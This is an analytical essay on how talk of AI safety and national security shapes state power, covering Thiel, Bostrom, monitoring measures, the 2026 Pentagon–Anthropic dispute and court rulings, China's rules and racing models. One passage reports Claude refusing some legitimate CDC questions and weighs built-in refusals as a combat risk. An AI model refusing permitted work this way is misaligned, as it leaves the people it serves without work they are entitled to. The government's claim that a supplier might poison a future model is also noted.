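The essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. It uses the word "existential" seven times, three times about a race with China and only once clearly about the danger AI itself could pose to humanity. Critics who follow Sears argue that such writing helps create the race it describes. They say leaders who believe the nation's survival depends on being first will reject a pause or a joint international project, even if the rival is not racing.

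Aschenbrenner replies that a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to work on safety. Anthropic did something similar when it delayed its next model. But Anthropic had never told its staff that losing its lead would destroy the country. A government that had justified a vast project on those grounds would find it much harder to stop and wait for the safety work.

His critics may overestimate how much language matters. Rivalry between great powers could cause both the talk of national security and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the talk would do little to bring about cooperation. And if China is trying to build superintelligence first, American essayists can't stop it by writing about humanity instead of national security. The critics' case is stronger when the rival's intentions are unclear, because leaders then have to rely on someone's description of them.

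### Thiel and the road to a world state

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that efforts to protect humanity could end in tyranny. In a Hoover Institution interview (2024), he discussed two stories from the early twentieth century in which the Antichrist becomes ruler of the world. Neither author explains convincingly why people submit. Thiel argues that since 1945 people have had civilisation-ending weapons to fear, so a would-be ruler could win power by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and offering peace and safety.

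In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale quotes Thiel as telling the New York Times that people's "default political solution" to existential risks is one-world governance. A world state would have no rival to check it and no foreign country to which its subjects could escape. Thiel thinks it would also need extremely effective policing. To control AI, the state would have to stop anyone from programming it, and so would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

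Thiel called his thesis speculative. He accepts that the technologies are dangerous but thinks that not developing them would be more dangerous, because people in a society without growth would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and drift towards dictatorship. *EA as Antichrist* lists among his premises that AI will not be very transformative and is therefore not a very large threat. Much of his argument depends on this premise, because if AI might kill most of humanity, many people would accept slower growth to prevent that.

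He also argues that people should worry more about a world state than about catastrophe because hardly anyone worries about a world state. But a danger can get little attention because it is unlikely. The film he discussed in the interview presented Americans with the choice of "one world or none" in 1946. Fear of nuclear war has been common ever since, but an arms race and then limited treaties followed rather than a world state. Sears's cases also suggest that frightened great powers are more likely to compete than to merge.

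Thiel has interests in this debate too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his investments, and that Palantir benefits from weak oversight of surveillance technology. Lichtenberg thinks the theology may well be sincere but objects that it closes the debate, since nobody can negotiate over AI rules with someone they consider a servant of the Antichrist.

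The article, however, reads too much into Thiel's latest essay. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI's views on the end of the world. It lists AI among the dangers that young people fear but doesn't discuss AI regulation. The Hoover interview is better evidence of Thiel's views on regulation.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

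Thiel was partly answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written that some dangers might require surveillance of everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

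His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics and confiscate batteries, but students would still work out how to make the bomb and people would hide some batteries. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city even if they died doing it, so the police would have to watch everybody to stop them.

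Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade. The present condition has three features: states can't reliably prevent crimes by individuals or small groups, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom writes that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to protect itself from a technology that lets individuals kill hundreds of millions, and that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invents the technology.

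Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reports that Bostrom also described a system in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras whose recordings AI would monitor. He told the paper that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". This is fair, because he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his article, quotes him as saying that the reason for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

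Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance the hypothesis is true, that if it is true devastation is certain without surveillance, and that surveillance would prevent it half the time. Surveillance would then remove a 10 per cent risk of devastation. If it also created a 15 per cent risk of permanent tyranny, and tyranny was just as bad, the world would be worse off with it. Bostrom gives no such figures, and nobody knows the real ones. But a politician who wanted surveillance could quote Bostrom's conclusion and leave out his conditions, which is the best reason to take Thiel's worry seriously.

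But a dangerous technology doesn't always lead to surveillance of everyone, as Bostrom's own example shows. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Inspectors can therefore track the material and the plants that produce it without monitoring most physicists.

### What would governments have to monitor?

The most capable AI models are also hard to make, because training them takes enormous amounts of computing. Biden's order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A single AI chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 7,900 years for a run of that size, so a developer would need about 32,000 such chips to finish in 90 days. A government can therefore look for these runs by looking for large data centres, without monitoring anyone's keystrokes.

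The main kinds of monitoring differ in whom they expose to officials.

| Measure | What officials would learn | Who comes under observation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Who is training a frontier model, and how they test it | A small number of developers |
| Location checks on advanced chips | Where the chips are | Chip makers and data-centre owners |
| Inspection of data centres | How much hardware is there and, at most, what it is computing | Operators, and customers if inspectors see their work |
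| Identity checks by cloud companies | Who rents large amounts of computing | Companies, universities and some individuals |
| Embedded evaluators | What a frontier firm is building | The firm's employees |
| Control of downloaded open-weight models | What people run on their own machines | Potentially anyone |

The first two measures are far from the surveillance that Thiel describes. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, but a chip's location reveals little about what anyone does with it. Inspections and identity checks monitor people more directly. Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models, and a later government could extend such a rule to Americans or to smaller customers.

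Evaluators inside a firm read internal messages and results, so they observe individual people, but only at a few companies whose employees know the evaluators are there. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, whom few libertarians regard as a step towards recording every citizen's conversations.

Of the measures in the table, the last is the most likely to go from something AI danger "could justify" to something it "will lead to". Once people have downloaded a dangerous open-weight model, counting chips or training runs will not reveal who is misusing it. To prevent all misuse at that point, a government would have to look inside private computers. It could avoid this by restricting the release beforehand, but that would take away some of the freedom that open-source developers want to protect. Governments may therefore have to choose between controlling the few people who publish such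 models and watching the many who use them.

Falling computing requirements could eventually cause the same problem. Suppose training a model with a particular dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations, and that number falls by a factor of three each year. After eight years, it would take about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, which a single chip could complete in about 14 months. A reporting threshold that covers a handful of firms today would then have to cover hobbyists or miss some of the danger. The factor of three is an assumption, but training a model of fixed ability has taken less computing every year, so thresholds based on computing can only work temporarily.

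Governments might not have to watch everyone when that time ran out. Bostrom mentions partial protections, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people don't need their own machines. Someone who used AI to design a virus would still need to make it, so officials could watch the suppliers instead of every computer. Cyberattacks require no comparable material that officials could control, so defenders would have to repair software faster than attackers found its flaws.

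Officials can also stretch a narrow power without any change in the technology. After 2001 the Patriot Act let American investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. The National Security Agency later used this provision to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed this, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year. Libertarians can fairly cite this case against anyone who promises that an AI law will reach only large developers. The provision's vague wording made the misuse possible, so the case is also a reason to specify exactly which data officials may collect and to let judges enforce the limit.

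### Control through a few large firms

A government could gain control over AI by allowing only a few firms to build it and then directing those firms, without having to watch the public. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, says Biden administration officials told him in 2024 that this was their plan. According to a quotation in PJ Media, a partisan conservative site, they told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he shouldn't fund AI start-ups. He paraphrased them as saying that the government would wrap these companies in a "cocoon", protecting them from competition and dictating what they did.

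If this account is accurate, it combines the two main accusations against AI safety, since large firms would get protection from rivals and the state would get control. But it comes from one participant with a strong interest in the subject. TechCrunch (2024) pointed out that nobody knew who else was in the meetings or how those people remembered them, and that Andreessen's firm had backed the AI companies xAI, Mistral and Character.AI. Andreessen had also published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023, before the meetings.

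Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a podcast on which Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz discussed meeting Jeff Zients, the president's chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. The meetings confirm that they had access to senior officials, but not that any of the three made the remarks. Sam Altman disputed Andreessen's account, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. Altman has an interest too, because many people took OpenAI to be one of the favoured companies.

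The administration's public actions don't fit the alleged plan well. In his order, Biden mostly asked for reports and tests, and he banned no start-up. In July 2024, an agency in Raimondo's department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. A government that wanted only two or three AI firms would probably have favored such restrictions. An official may still have said something close to what Andreessen remembers, since officials sometimes discuss ideas that never become policy.

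The story has outlasted the policy it describes. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that in March 2026 David Sacks replied "True" to an old video of Andreessen's account and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. In September, PJ Media used the same account against Amodei's call for a slower pace. It is fair to scrutinize moves between government and Anthropic, but a later job doesn't show what someone said in a meeting in 2024.

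Adam Thierer writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major revolution in communications technology has produced calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. He notes that talk of nationalising AI revived after Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" forms, such as shares or profit-sharing, because officials would then have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop, and competition would no longer sort good ideas from bad ones.

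The example of Mythos supports the view that warnings from AI firms can prompt demands for state control. But many of the proposals Thierer attacks have little to do with safety. Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have discussed taking shares in them or a part of their profits. People could support either idea because AI is profitable, even if they thought it perfectly safe. Thierer himself would accept broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, which could include some of the testing rules that safety advocates want.

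### The critique from the left

Critics on the left fear that the word "safety" will be used to serve the police and the armed forces. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) draws on work by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa to compare talk of AI safety with American civil rights policy in the 1940s. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless violence by white mobs, which made police violence look legitimate as long as it followed procedure. Reformers ended up modernising the police, and their reforms helped to fill America's prisons and prepare the way for police surveillance.

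Chen worries that "safe AI" will narrow reform in a similar way, so that activists can demand an audit of a surveillance system but can't object to the surveillance itself. For example, a safety audit might equalise the error rates of a police face recognition system that misidentifies Black people more often than white people. The police could then use the system with more confidence on everyone. This risk is real, but Chen argues from an analogy and doesn't identify a case in which AI safety policy has enlarged a police force.

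Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a more detailed argument about the military in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which compares AI safety with the older discipline of safety engineering. During the Cold War, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr held that experts should calculate a technology's risks, while society should decide through democratic institutions how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which engineers could then test a design against.

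Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI has no agreed limits of this kind, so AI firms and safety organisations have set their own. These groups have borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" and given them weaker meanings, which the researchers call "safety revisionism". For example, a model might pass a safety test because it refuses to explain how to build a weapon. An army could not learn from that test how often the model mistakes an ambulance for a tank. If the army bought the model anyway because China might get ahead, safety claims would have helped to sell an unsafe product.

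This is a good objection to weak tests, and it applies to any government that accepts a firm's safety claims when buying AI. But Khlaaf and Myers West treat people who warn about existential risk and people who want rapid military adoption as largely one group. Aschenbrenner nearly fits this description, but Lifland, who wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, does not. A warning that nobody can reliably control an AI system is, on its face, a reason to keep that system out of weapons.

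In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) reports that the institute would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech fell outside its remit. The article compares this to checking who the pilot is while ignoring the safety of the aircraft, because an AI system that runs a power grid could fail without any attacker.

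In securitisation terms, the government had moved from talking about risks towards talking about threats. This pushed aside discrimination, which campaigners against present harms care about most. The fear that the institute would ignore dangers without a human attacker has proved less accurate, since it helps to fund METR, whose main concern is losing control of AI systems. The new name gave the institute no power to block a model or police anyone, so the change is better evidence of a narrower agenda than of a more powerful state.

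### Security as a reason to remove rules

Politicians can also use national security to argue for less regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". The speaker, like Aschenbrenner, names China as the threat and the nation as the thing to protect, but the exceptional measure is to remove safety rules that might slow American firms.

Abiri gives several examples from early 2025. Trump treated AI safeguards as threats to American leadership. In a speech at a summit in Paris, Vice President Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned about authoritarian governments that use AI for military and intelligence purposes. OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Supporters of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws also warned that America would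 lose the AI race without it.

This argument assumes that faster development produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows firms down substantially, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the safety given up. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Amodei's estimate that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months also gives reason to doubt that a lead would last.

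Abiri is less convincing on the burden of rules. He points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry, but carmakers had years to adapt, and an AI firm might lose its lead in months. Some rules are also more burdensome than others. A reporting duty takes some staff time, while a 90-day wait before using a new model could use up a quarter to a half of the American lead on Amodei's figures. Abiri's argument is therefore a strong case against scrapping all safety rules but a weaker defence of any particular one.

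In 2025, politicians in Washington clearly used security language more often to justify deregulation than to expand state power. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, which ended the duty to report large training runs. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it. The new laws in California and New York mainly required disclosure and incident reports. Abiri gives examples but no systematic count, so this comparison is rough, and it would look different for China or the European Union.

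The balance became less clear in 2026. Members of Congress introduced bills to license evaluators, authorize emergency orders and create a cabinet-level AI agency, though none had become law by the end of November. Trump refused to slow AI down and signed only a voluntary accord with the firms, but in June his administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models.

A government can loosen the rules on AI firms while increasing its own power over them, because rules that protect the public are different from powers that serve the state. Officials who believe they are in a race may repeal a firm's duty to publish its safety tests and also demand early access to its models for the intelligence services. Libertarians who count only the number of regulations would see less state control, even though the state's hold over the technology had grown.

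## How have governments used their power over AI firms?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic three days to drop two safety limits on its model Claude or lose its government work. Officials punished the firm for being more cautious than they wanted, whereas people who distrust talk of AI danger expect officials to use such talk as a reason to control firms. Two federal courts have since ruled on the government's actions, and the rulings partly conflict.

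### The two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial one. The terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

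The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from someone else.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

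Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision, though better technology might change that. He also thought surveillance law had not kept up with AI. For example, a government might lawfully hold millions of records about its citizens that it has never had the staff to read. An AI system could read them all, and requiring surveillance to be lawful would then protect people much less than it used to.

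The Pentagon's case rests on accountability, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Hegseth told the firm that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, so these weapons would still have been subject to rules without Anthropic's limit. But officials can rewrite that policy by themselves, while they needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

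### From ultimatum to blacklist

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from every federal agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to force it to comply. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

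Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

This last measure could have done the most damage. A manufacturer that earned $1 billion a year from the Pentagon and used Claude only to answer customers' questions about spare parts would drop Claude to protect its contracts, even though that use had nothing to do with weapons. According to the opinion reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, government lawyers later told the court that contractors would not lose military work over unrelated uses of Claude. Hegseth's public statement had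 contained no such exception.

The Conversation's *From oversight to coercion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was hardly a neutral judge. Still, the deal shows that one firm's refusal may achieve little when a competitor is ready to take its place.

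The Conversation also notes that the military was still using Claude to choose bombing targets in Iran a week after the ban. This makes it hard to believe that commanders seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic, although the six-month transition allowed the continued use and replacing software during a war takes time.

The Pentagon made the label official in two letters dated 3 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In a 4 March email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating, he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

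The official reason was therefore national security. The only safety Hegseth mentioned in his announcement was that of American troops.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon's two letters relied on separate laws, and Anthropic challenged the letters in separate courts on 9 March. Lin's court in San Francisco took the case about the older law, which also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, took the case about a 2018 law on government purchasing.

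On 26 March Lin blocked the measures before her while the case continued. She wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. The administration appealed (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026), but Lin decided the case itself in August.

In that ruling, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond and misused the law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. By then the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the firm might poison a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it, and the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss the problem. Lin left the Pentagon free to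 stop buying Claude but forbade the wider punishment, which Anthropic said would have cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The judges in Washington were much more willing to defer to the military. In April they declined to suspend the label under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in a war. On 25 September they upheld the label by two votes to one.

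The wording of the 2018 law explains part of the difference. It covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law. The courts do conflict on free speech, because Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and the majority in Washington rejected that claim.

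The majority also relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, while Lin stressed that the two disputed limits were only contractual. Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests whatever the contract allows. In 2025 Claude refused some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. A similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths, so the majority's worry is reasonable.

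But that worry is a reason to test a model or buy a different one. Other AI firms also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. If built-in refusals are enough for the label, a defense secretary could apply it to almost any AI supplier he disliked. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that the law covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

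Groups that disagree about AI regulation filed briefs in the Washington case that supported Anthropic or opposed the label. They included the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Many were mainly concerned that the government could ruin a supplier for disagreeing with it. Bullock's worry, noted in the discussion of Anthropic's draft bill, that a president might use AI powers against a company he disliked had already come true under laws that weren't written for AI.

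The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, sides with the government. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. In November the institute urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world (Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). This is what critics of AI safety discourse predict, since the government's allies were using a firm's warnings to argue for more state control over that firm. However, this is an advocate's argument, and it came after the judges had already ruled for the Pentagon on other grounds.

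On 18 November, the government also opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had still not decided whether to grant one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still use Claude, and so can contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

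### The White House and frontier AI

The Pentagon's demand matched a broader policy of removing restrictions on AI. After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for removing "red tape". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the plan recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risks. The administration also renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it the new task of protecting American firms from burdensome foreign rules.

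Kraus attributes some of this to a belief among Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. That would help explain why Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company even though the dispute was about weapons and surveillance.

The Trump administration objected to some restrictions on what models say but supported others. A 2025 order against "woke AI" told federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Firms could still sell different models to everyone else, but a large enough customer can influence how firms train all their models. In December 2025, Trump issued a separate order aimed at state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws alone, so he needed courts or Congress to agree.

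In 2026 the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos led the government to change its approach somewhat. According to Hatheway, the New York Times reported on 4 May that the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives on how to vet new models before release. One option would have put the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge. The next day the renamed institute announced voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

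The review would not necessarily have let the government block a model. Its most certain effect would have been to let intelligence agencies see new models before anyone else outside the firms. The agencies could have warned software makers about flaws a model had found, which would have made the public safer, but they could also have kept some flaws secret for spying. The National Security Agency, which does both kinds of work, had reportedly begun using Mythos in April, while government lawyers were defending the label in court against the model's maker. Under that option, the agency would have helped review models that it also wanted to use.

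In September, Trump refused to slow AI development, but on the 29th he and the heads of six technology firms signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord did not need Congress's approval, and courts cannot enforce voluntary promises like these. Four days earlier, the judges in Washington had upheld the label against Anthropic, so the firms had a recent example of what could happen to a company that refused the government. That is a reason to be careful about calling such agreements voluntary, though it doesn't show that any of the firms signed out of fear.

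### China's rules on content and security

China's government uses the same set of rules for safety and for political control. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent discrimination. It also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Article 17 requires a "security assessment" of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 14, a provider that finds its model has produced illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

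A 2024 technical standard turned these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks, and the first group is violations of core socialist values. Others include discrimination, trade secret theft and invasion of privacy. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks, and at least 90 per cent of the answers they sample must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. A model must therefore reliably avoid forbidden political subjects to pass the same assessment that checks it for racial bias.

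Some of this strengthens safeguards in ways that safety advocates elsewhere would recognise. But the measures mainly govern what the public can read, and they exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese firm could train a model with dangerous abilities and use it internally without an assessment under these rules, even though many safety researchers most fear a loss of control at that stage.

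Chinese firms also have far weaker protection than Anthropic had against an official who abuses these powers. Government agencies wrote the measures, and Chinese courts cannot strike down ministerial rules. A firm can sue over a particular decision, but the courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The national legislature rarely challenges the government in public.

### Safety as a reason and safeguards as a target

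The table compares the main binding acts. It leaves out the vetting plan, the testing agreements and the accord because none of them compelled firms to do anything.

| Government act | Stated reason | Effect on safeguards | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's duty to report large training runs (2023) | Safety and national security | Raised them | Congress and the courts; Trump revoked it |
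| Trump's revocation of Biden's order (2025) | American leadership in AI | Lowered them | Congress, by putting the duty into law |
| Order against "woke AI" (2025) | Ideological bias | Mainly changed content | Congress and the courts |
| Order against state AI laws (2025) | American dominance in AI | Would lower them if it succeeded | Congress and the courts |
| Pentagon's clause on lawful use (2026) | Military need | Removed suppliers' own limits | Congress |
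| Ban and label against Anthropic (2026) | National security | Penalised a firm for keeping its limits | Two federal courts and Congress |
| China's Interim Measures (2023) | National security and social order | Raised some and extended censorship | No independent body |

Officials cited safety or national security as a reason for three of the seven acts: Biden's order, China's measures, and the ban and label against Anthropic. They named safety as well as security only for Biden's order. Two acts targeted safeguards that firms had set for themselves: the Pentagon's clause on lawful use, and the ban and label that Trump and Hegseth imposed on Anthropic. The ban fits the pattern of securitisation, but the exceptional measure penalised a firm for caution. The forced suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June would be an eighth case, and how it should be classified depends on the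 government's grounds.

The table has so few cases that one more could change the balance, and it over-represents the United States, where court records make disputes unusually visible. Still, the US administration has since 2025 used the strongest powers in the table to get fewer restrictions on its own use of AI, which doesn't fit the prediction that governments will mostly use AI safety as an excuse to control firms. Civil libertarians and safety advocates therefore share an interest in limiting those powers, even if they disagree about granting new ones.

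The checks on the Pentagon have worked unevenly. Lin stopped the government-wide ban 27 days after Trump announced it, but the label under the 2018 law has remained in force since March. Congress could change the law without waiting for the judges. In July a defence bill for the following year contained a clause that would forbid the government to label an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon could still buy from another supplier.

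## Can government oversight reduce AI risk?

An AI firm that spends extra months making a model safe may lose customers to a firm that doesn't. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) treat this as a collective action problem, in which each firm follows its own interest and the result is bad for all of them. They argue that solving it requires regulation. (Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was then at OpenAI.) Whether regulation works depends on how well officials can detect carelessness and which firms the law covers.

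### Why competing firms rush

Suppose two firms each choose whether to develop a new model carefully or quickly. The table shows invented profits, with each firm's own profit first and its rival's second.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival is careful, a firm earns 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If its rival rushes, it earns 2 by rushing and 1 by taking care. Each firm earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 2, even if neither is reckless by nature. They would each have earned 3 if both had taken care. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each firm gains by breaking it.

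Suppose a government fines firms that rush. A firm weighs the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. An expected fine of 1.5 cuts the profit from rushing to 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, so being careful pays better in both cases. Any expected fine above 1 works, because rushing never earns a firm more than 1 beyond what it would earn by being careful. But if the regulator catches only one rushing firm in four, the fine itself has to exceed 4, which is more than a firm can earn by rushing. A regulator that rarely catches firms therefore needs ruinous fines, which judges and politicians may refuse to impose.

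This result is weaker if the law doesn't cover a rival abroad. The rival faces no fine, so it rushes. The home firm still takes care, because it earns 1 that way and less than 1 if it rushes and risks the fine. One careful firm may be better than none, but the careless firm now earns 4 and probably has most of the customers. The home firm's earnings have fallen from 2 to 1, so it will ask for the rule's repeal. A government can reduce the problem by applying its rule to every firm that sells in its market, including foreign ones, but this doesn't cover foreign firms that sell only elsewhere.

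The table also assumes that firms gain by rushing, which isn't always true. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a race in which an unsafe firm works faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize for finishing first is large, the model implies that firms will settle on safety by themselves only when the risk of disaster is above about 78 per cent. Their combined profits would be higher with safety once the risk passes 33 per cent, so between these figures they need outside pressure even to serve their own interests. The model leaves out harm to everyone else, and including it would justify intervention at much lower risks. If the risk is very low, however, a rule mostly delays useful products, and nobody knows how large the risk from the next generation of AI models is.

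### A weak rule can lower safety

Many companies sell products built on another firm's AI system, such as a medical chatbot based on a general-purpose one. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied what happens when the law binds only one of these companies. In their model, a developer builds the general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer builds the system to a chosen level of safety, which the specialist can raise but not lower. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

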